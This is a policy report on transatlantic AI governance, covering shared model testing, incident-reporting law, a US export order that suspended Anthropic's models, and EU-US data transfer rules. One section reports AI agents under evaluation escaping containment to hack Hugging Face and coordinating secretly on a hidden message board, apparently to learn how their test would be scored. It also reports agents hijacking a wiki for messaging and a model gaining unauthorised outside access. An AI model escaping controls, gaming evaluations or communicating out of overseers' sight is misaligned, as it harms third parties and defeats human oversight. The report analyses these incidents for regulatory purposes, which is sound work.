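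However, mutual recognition can work without a fixed test. Under the medicines agreement, each side recognises the other's inspectorates, and each has been able to update its manufacturing rules since. An agreement on AI could likewise recognise a competent testing body and specify what its results must contain, such as the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. The testers could then replace the tests as often as necessary.

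The Code already works roughly this way. It requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" without naming a benchmark. Its drafters also recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An expiry date in a transatlantic agreement would add protection.

The case against relying on a single test is stronger. Developers could train their models to pass it, and one mistake in its design would mislead both governments. Two teams working separately will sometimes find different flaws. It therefore makes sense for the two offices to share methods and results widely but test separately for the worst dangers, even if this takes companies extra time.

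### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how the reporting rules work in practice. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped from the test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an unknown attacker had hacked its servers (Al Jazeera, *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*). On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*).

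The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the agents' test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score it.

Deadlines run from the day a company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. For OpenAI, that could have been any day from the end of the attack to its own announcement.

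| Rules | Whom OpenAI would have to tell | Deadline if it knew on 13 July | Deadline if it knew on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (serious cybersecurity breach) | AI Office | 18 July | 26 July |
| California's SB 53, if it applied | Office of Emergency Services | 28 July | 5 August |
| US federal practice | Nobody | None | None |

Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

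OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which does not give a date. Commission officials have said that the company told them before the incident became public. If they meant before 21 July, OpenAI met the five-day deadline, provided it had not suspected its own models before 16 July. Even if the report was late, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for it.

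Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. That may have been true of Parliament. Under the Code, incident reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but there is no provision for sending copies to legislators, so the AI Office could have known about the attack for days before they did.

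The Code and SB 53 also don't require a developer to warn the victim. The European trade association DIGITAL SME points out that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own.

### Did the law require a report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for models under test applies here. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably does, which would mean OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future break-ins.

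The second view seems more convincing here. DIGITAL SME notes that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The Code also counts versions with fewer safeguards as versions of the same model and applies the reporting duty throughout a model's life, although it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

The five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach comes from the Code, which OpenAI signed. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, but does not mention cyberattacks. Meta did not sign the Code, so it would have only the Act's vaguer duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

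California's law probably did not require a report. Most of its categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm as the law defines it. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' hidden message board might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents evaded its controls without deceiving anyone.

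California still sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Smaller incidents show how much the European reporting duty depends on a company's own judgement. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

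Accounts differ on whether OpenAI told the EU about another case, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv reported that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. The takeover happened in the spring, so the date would show whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after the larger scandal.

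Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its formal questions after finding both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Companies may therefore gain little by reporting less at the start.

### One form for several authorities

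Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted it by July 2025, two months before California's governor signed SB 53. The United States and the EU therefore have few established reporting practices to change.

The forms are already similar. California requires the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The first EU report covers the date and description in more detail, so a company could add a line for each of the other two items and send the same document to both. A report that meets the EU's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would also meet California's ordinary deadline of 15 days. From January 2027, the company would have to report within 72 hours to comply with New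 York's law as well.

The definitions are the bigger problem, but SB 53 includes a partial remedy. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document then complies with the state's reporting rules. Foreign laws do not qualify, so California cannot designate the EU's rules.

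CAISI, which already issues guidance on incidents, could, however, publish guidance with the same definitions and deadlines as the Code, plus California's 24-hour rule. If California designated that guidance, one report could satisfy the state and the EU without a new act of Congress or a treaty. The Trump administration might refuse to copy a European rule but accept the same text from the international network of evaluation institutes.

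The company itself would probably still have to send the report to each authority. SB 53 lets California officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign regulators.

Developers may also hesitate to write frankly. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data breach notification under the GDPR and doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The Commission's assurance does not bind American courts. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not prevent their use as evidence in a lawsuit.

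## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models?

An order from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic's newest public model unavailable to all customers worldwide for almost three weeks in June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Americans lost access too. The department gave European users no notice. This is the clearest case of what happens when one side acts alone on a frontier model.

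### From release to shutdown in three days

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that helps trusted organisations find flaws in important software. Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing a week earlier. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

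Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that it could help people carry out cyberattacks.

Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first called to ask the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving any details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Administration officials said Anthropic had brushed them off. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico reporting that they described export controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging.

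The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave any foreign national access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specifics about the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

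Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. Access then came back in stages.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
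| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations |
| September | Public | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The organisations approved on 26 June operate or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's second letter also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

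By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the US government early access to the company's most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic describes its promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones Commerce insisted on. The department can restrict access again when it sees fit, Axios reported, and none of the promises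 gives the EU a say in that decision.

### How using a model became an export

Commerce normally controls exports through public lists of goods and technologies, but it can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends these letters fairly regularly for chips bound for China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

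The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to France. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Lutnick applied it to the two models, so Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access.

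It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. A user sends text and gets text back without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department took the same view of remote access to software. A bill to let Commerce regulate remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests at least its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to all foreigners, including Europeans.

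Commerce's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers and so copies much of its ability. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it, so the possibility of copying alone has not been enough to trigger the rule before. The critics seem to have the better legal argument. They may never get a ruling, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

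Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, and whether other public models had the same abilities.

The order has already changed how developers can treat the government's voluntary tests. When asked in July how officials could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the company's GPT-6 Astra model. He called the process voluntary but added, "we of course did it", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026).

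### What Europe lost

The EU had less access to lose than some reports implied. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April. By May, White House officials had rejected its plan to share the model with several dozen more organisations, citing security, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. After a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which wanted the model for defence. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the two sides were still negotiating how to keep the access secure, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency was not yet using the model. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off, but the agency probably had only an offer of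 access at that point.

Ordinary European customers lost access to Fable 5, which they had been able to use for three days. Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, asked for an exemption, but the White House told it there was "zero chance" of one.

The Commission responded cautiously at first, saying that weekend that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". On Monday, 15 June, Virkkunen wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

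Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory at the G7 summit in Evian, France, two days later. At a lunch with leaders and technology executives, she said both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best AI models. "We test planes before flying them," she said, and suggested that the EU and the United States could lead on AI safety as they do in aviation. Payne and Brice reported for Reuters that she also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The AI Act gives the Commission similar powers.

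The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They did not agree on one. In September, Virkkunen still described access as a subject for G7 discussion.

A senior EU official raised the ban in Washington in the week of 22 June. Virkkunen said in an interview that she had also raised it with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. These talks may have helped, but Commerce's first exemptions, on 26 June, went only to American organisations. The EU had joined Pax Silica the day before, with no published promise of model access in return.

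ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. It could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported. But it got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The June order explains only part of the Mythos delay. Anthropic and the EU also argued for months about the scope of access, and the EU had to arrange a secure way to use the model.

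### A new argument for technological sovereignty

The Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package in early June, before the order. The package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the final laws. Virkkunen used the cutoff to call for their "swift adoption". France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said "we cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

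Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, reports that Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, presented digital sovereignty as trusted cooperation with the United States. But Viola warned that limits on access could make the policy more defensive by adding to fears that outsiders can switch critical technologies on and off.

The clearest direct effect came on 7 July in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets the best models. It promised three things that bear on the June order:

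- By the end of 2026, a blueprint will set out how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking skills, and what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws it.
- The Commission and member states will look into buying access jointly.
- The EU will set up its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027.

The blueprint will not bind developers, let alone the US Commerce Department. Bertuzzi (2026) concluded that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. That judgment is harsh but mostly right in the short term, because a contingency plan cannot replace a model that no European company makes.

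The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also considers full sovereignty unachievable. It expects European governments to move national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American ones. Its example is France's domestic intelligence agency, which announced in June that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product. A change of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare, so the order probably did not cause it, but the order does make such choices easier to defend.

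### Were speed and secrecy necessary?

There are good reasons for the government to be able to act fast. If a model with dangerous hacking skills is open to hundreds of millions of people and someone knows how to get past its safeguards, each day of consultation gives attackers more time to use it. A warning to dozens of governments might leak, and if it were detailed enough to persuade them, attackers could learn from it what to look for. Officials had failed to get their way by phone, so they used a tool that worked within hours. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a transparent process set by law.

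The evidence that this case was an emergency is weaker. Officials believed the technique unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result. It also says researchers at CAISI, which Kessler said assesses such risks for Commerce, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, the shutdown removed little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

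The urgency also doesn't explain why the order covered only foreigners. Its terms barred a Danish hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but did not bar an American criminal. The criminal lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

Consultation would not have prevented most of the disruption. An exemption for Europeans would have done little for Fable 5, because Anthropic would still have had to check who was European. It could have worked for Mythos 5, which went to a limited number of known organisations. Commerce drew up a list of trusted American organisations within two weeks and could have included allied defenders. The direct harm from not consulting was therefore fairly small, perhaps a few weeks of lost access for a few allied organisations.

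The indirect cost is probably larger, though nobody seems to have measured it. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, and prominent critics said the decision hurt the United States' own interests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find out which of their systems and foreign employees depended on the models, and to prepare for controls on other models. A European company that follows this advice may choose a second supplier, and the German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

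The same analysis proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, built around the cybersecurity mutual recognition agreement that the two sides promised to pursue in their 2025 trade deal. Even a contact point on each side and an agreed list of allied defenders who keep their access in an emergency would have helped in June. Commerce could have called the Commission that Friday afternoon, without giving technical details, and still sent its letter at 5:21.

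## Why are transatlantic data rules unstable, and how does that affect AI?

In June 2026 the US government cut Europeans off from an American model within hours. The EU, in turn, can stop transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. Its Court of Justice has twice annulled the main legal basis for these transfers, and an appeal against the third is pending. EU law demands lasting protection from American surveillance, but the United States has offered it mainly through executive orders. The US government has also begun to restrict exports of Americans' data, though to China and a few other countries rather than to Europe.

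### How personal data may leave the EU

The GDPR allows three kinds of transfer:

- If the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for a country, companies can send data there without further permission.
- Without one, a company needs its own safeguards. Most use standard contractual clauses, a contract written by the Commission in which the foreign recipient promises European levels of protection.
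- A few exceptions cover particular situations, such as a person's explicit consent. Regulators read them narrowly, so they rarely support routine transfers.

Regulators usually treat it as a transfer out of the EU when a contractor in Texas or Beijing opens a file stored in Dublin, even though the file stays on its server.

### Two annulments

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The case reached the Court of Justice, which in 2015 annulled Safe Harbour, the first adequacy decision for American companies (*Schrems I*). The Court objected that US authorities could access the content of communications on a general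 basis and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department. The Court annulled Privacy Shield in 2020 (*Schrems II*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795 of 10 July 2023* (2023), the adequacy decision now in force, summarises the Court's two reasons. American law did not limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and Europeans could not take a complaint to a body with guarantees essentially equivalent to those of a court.

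The 2020 judgment left standard contractual clauses in place but required companies to check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to comply with them. Meta kept using these clauses, and in May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined it €1.2 billion because the clauses did not protect users' data from US surveillance.

| Arrangement | In force | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000 to 2015 | Annulled in *Schrems I* |
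| Privacy Shield | 2016 to 2020 | Annulled in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

### What the Data Privacy Framework added

The current framework has a commercial part and a surveillance part. Under the commercial part, American companies certify each year to the Commerce Department that they follow a set of privacy principles, and the FTC can act against those that break them. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

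The surveillance half of the transatlantic data rules depends on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and it created a way for people to complain about surveillance.

If a woman in Ghent suspects that an American agency has read her emails, she can complain to the Belgian data protection authority without proving that anyone collected her data. The complaint goes to a civil liberties officer in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, who can order agencies to delete data. The officer replies with a standard sentence that neither confirms nor denies surveillance. She then has 60 days to appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges hear the case. A special advocate with access to the secret file represents her interests, but she never sees the file.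 The judges can issue decisions that bind the intelligence agencies, but she receives the same standard sentence.

This is an improvement on the ombudsperson, at least on paper, but the review court is part of the executive branch. The Attorney General appoints its judges for four-year terms and may dismiss them only for cause, under rules that the executive wrote and can change. The Commission's decision therefore allows an immediate suspension if the president weakens the order.

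The framework also depends on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that is supposed to review the complaints system every year. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. They are still challenging the removals in court as unlawful.

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court, which sits one level below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) explains that the judges accepted a review court created by the US executive because EU law requires essentially equivalent safeguards, not identical institutions. They also held that intelligence agencies need no prior approval for bulk collection if a court can review it afterwards,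 and that the review court meets this requirement.

The judges looked only at the situation in 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice had previously taken later developments into account. The judgment is therefore weak evidence that the framework would survive a review that considered events since Trump returned to office.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

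- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- A tribunal must be established by law, and an executive order is not enough.
- Agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.
- The president may secretly add to the permitted purposes of bulk collection.

The second ground probably threatens the framework most, because if Latombe won on it, the United States might need an act of Congress to fix the problem.

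The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026, and it may never decide these questions. The law professor Theodore Christakis, quoted by Cross-Border Data Forum, expects it to reject the appeal because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of other internet users. Another expert in the same discussion thinks the judges will be eager to rule on the substance. If Christakis is right, the framework will stay in force but remain "legally untested at the Court of Justice", as *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) described it after the first judgment.

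### The FTC loses its independence

The newest problem is on the commercial side. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, a few weeks after the removals at the oversight board, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reported. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason.

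The Commission's adequacy decision describes the FTC as independent and states that a president can remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The US Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter has made that description wrong. Schrems's organisation, noyb, wrote to the Commission the day after the ruling, in *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). It asked for an orderly withdrawal from the framework and counted more than 250 references to FTC independence in the adequacy decision, according to PPC Land. The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more diplomatic and asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

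Officials on both sides say the framework is safe. At a conference in November, Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints reach it, because they go first to the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitrator. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side and does not affect other ways of transferring data, Duball reports.

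This is a fair description of daily practice. But the critics seem to have the better legal argument, because the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisor, and the Commission wrote in its own decision that there should be one.

There may be a simple repair. In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), Max Noll suggests that the president could restore the independence of the FTC's work on European data by executive order, so that it would rest on the same basis as the review court's, but he doubts there is enough goodwill for this. An opinion piece published by the professional association IAPP disputes that the review court falls along with the FTC's independence. Noll's reading supports that position, because the ruling was about limits that Congress puts on the president, whereas the review court's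 protections come from the executive itself.

The effect of losing the framework would depend on which half failed. If the Court of Justice annulled it only because of the FTC, companies could switch to standard clauses, which they can enforce as contracts and European authorities supervise. Losing the executive order or the review court would put those clauses at risk too, because companies cite the same American safeguards when they assess whether the clauses provide enough protection. Schrems had been drafting a new challenge since at least August 2026 but had not filed it by mid-November.

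### The CLOUD Act and Section 702

The dispute is essentially about what data American authorities can demand from American companies. Keeping data in Europe does not reliably protect it from either of the two relevant laws.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US criminal investigators with a warrant or another valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. The GDPR recognises a foreign order only if it rests on an international agreement, so a provider could have to break one law to obey the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements with the United States, but the EU's talks, which opened in 2019, have moved slowly. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without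 French consent.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws at least partly on information collected this way, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

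Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Collection continued because in March a secret court had approved it for a year, and the law keeps such approvals valid until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that this one expires on 17 March 2027. Yahoo tried to refuse an order during a similar gap in 2008 and lost.

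If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to seek a court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). That would protect ordinary Europeans more strongly than anything the Commission has negotiated, but it is unlikely to last. Two Republican senators have already asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, while Baratta, in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026),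 expected the new Democratic majority to reform the programme if it got the chance. Congress had apparently not settled the matter by early December.

The reform under discussion, which privacy groups want, would not help Europeans much. It would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but searches for Europeans' communications would still not need one.

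### The American turn to restricting data

For decades the United States argued for free data flows and had no general limit on selling personal data abroad. That changed in February 2024, when President Biden signed an executive order warning that hostile governments could use Americans' data to blackmail people, track soldiers and improve their AI. The Justice Department turned the order into a rule that took effect in April 2025. The Trump administration kept the rule, which is unusual for a Biden policy on technology.

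The rule named six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies, including those in Europe, that are at least half owned by these countries or by firms and people linked to them. It applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the biometric data or precise locations of more than 1,000, and the health or financial records of more than 10,000. Americans may not sell such data to the listed countries. They may hire a supplier or accept an investor from there if they follow security requirements that prevent access to the data, but this exception does not cover genomic data.

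| | US bulk data rule | GDPR transfer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | National security | Fundamental rights |
| Restricted destinations | Six named countries and linked companies | Every country without an adequacy decision |
| Smallest amount covered | Data on more than 100 to 100,000 people, by type | Data on one person |
| Anonymised data | Covered | Not covered |

Each set of rules covers some transfers that the other does not. An American laboratory that sends 20,000 anonymised patient records to a Chinese AI developer would break the US rule, but a European laboratory that did the same might not break the GDPR if nobody could identify the patients. Storing one German's chat history on a server in Beijing raises a GDPR problem but falls far below any US threshold.

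### TikTok and DeepSeek

The EU has no list of hostile countries for personal data. Its authorities apply the *Schrems* test to China case by case.

In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, €530 million. Most of the fine was for letting staff in China open European users' data remotely. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses but had not shown that the data had European-standard protection from Chinese intelligence and counter-espionage laws. The authority gave it six months to comply or stop the transfers, and TikTok appealed. TikTok had said during the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China. It then found that it had stored some there, and the authority opened a second inquiry.

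DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was a simpler case. Its chatbot sent users' conversations to China, and the company had no office in the EU. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek answered that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because she had little hope of enforcing an order against the company.

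These orders concerned the app. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which a European company can run on its own servers without transferring data to China. The company may still have other reasons for caution, such as security flaws.

Meta's fine for transfers to the United States was more than twice TikTok's for transfers to China. American officials find this hard to understand, but the fines do not rank the threat each country poses. The size of a fine depends partly on the company's turnover and on how long and how widely it broke the rules, and the GDPR's transfer rules make no exception for allies. The practical difference between the two countries is that only the United States has negotiated limits on surveillance and a court to hear complaints.

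### Use one: training on European data

A developer needs one legal ground to train on personal data and another to send that data abroad. The first has become easier to establish. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can sometimes rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, if those interests outweigh people's rights. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

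In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR. The proposal would confirm legitimate interests as a possible ground for AI training, give people an unconditional right to object, and allow for sensitive data that remains after a developer has tried to remove it. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same file could count as personal only for companies able to identify the people in it. The board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition. The AI omnibus, from the same package, is already law, but the data changes were still a proposal in early December. The present GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree on them.

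The proposal would not change the transfer rules, although the narrower definition could exempt some coded data from them. Under the Data Privacy Framework's principles, a certified developer that wants to train a model on data it received for another purpose must at least let people opt out. For health and other sensitive data, it generally needs their active consent. The framework excludes journalistic material and media archives, so a French newspaper that licenses its archive to an American developer needs another basis, such as standard clauses, for transferring the personal data in it.

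An annulment would create a problem for existing models, because a company can return or delete a database but cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. Authorities would probably concentrate on new transfers, as they did after 2020, but nobody has tested how far their powers extend.

### Use two: an American model in a European hospital

Suppose the hospital in Ghent wants a language model to summarise patient records. Its choice of host decides which risks it takes on.

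| Set-up | Data transfer | Can US authorities demand the data? |
|---|---|---|
| American provider, servers in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| American provider, servers in the EU | Possibly, through remote support | Yes, under the CLOUD Act |
| Hospital or European provider runs an open-weight model in the EU | No | Usually not from the host |

Encryption protects records sent to an AI model less than it protects stored files. A provider cannot hand over readable copies of stored files that only the customer can decrypt. But a model normally has to process a record in plain text to summarise it, so the provider's computers hold the readable text for at least a moment. The hospital can reduce this risk by removing names first and by forbidding the provider to keep the records or train on them.

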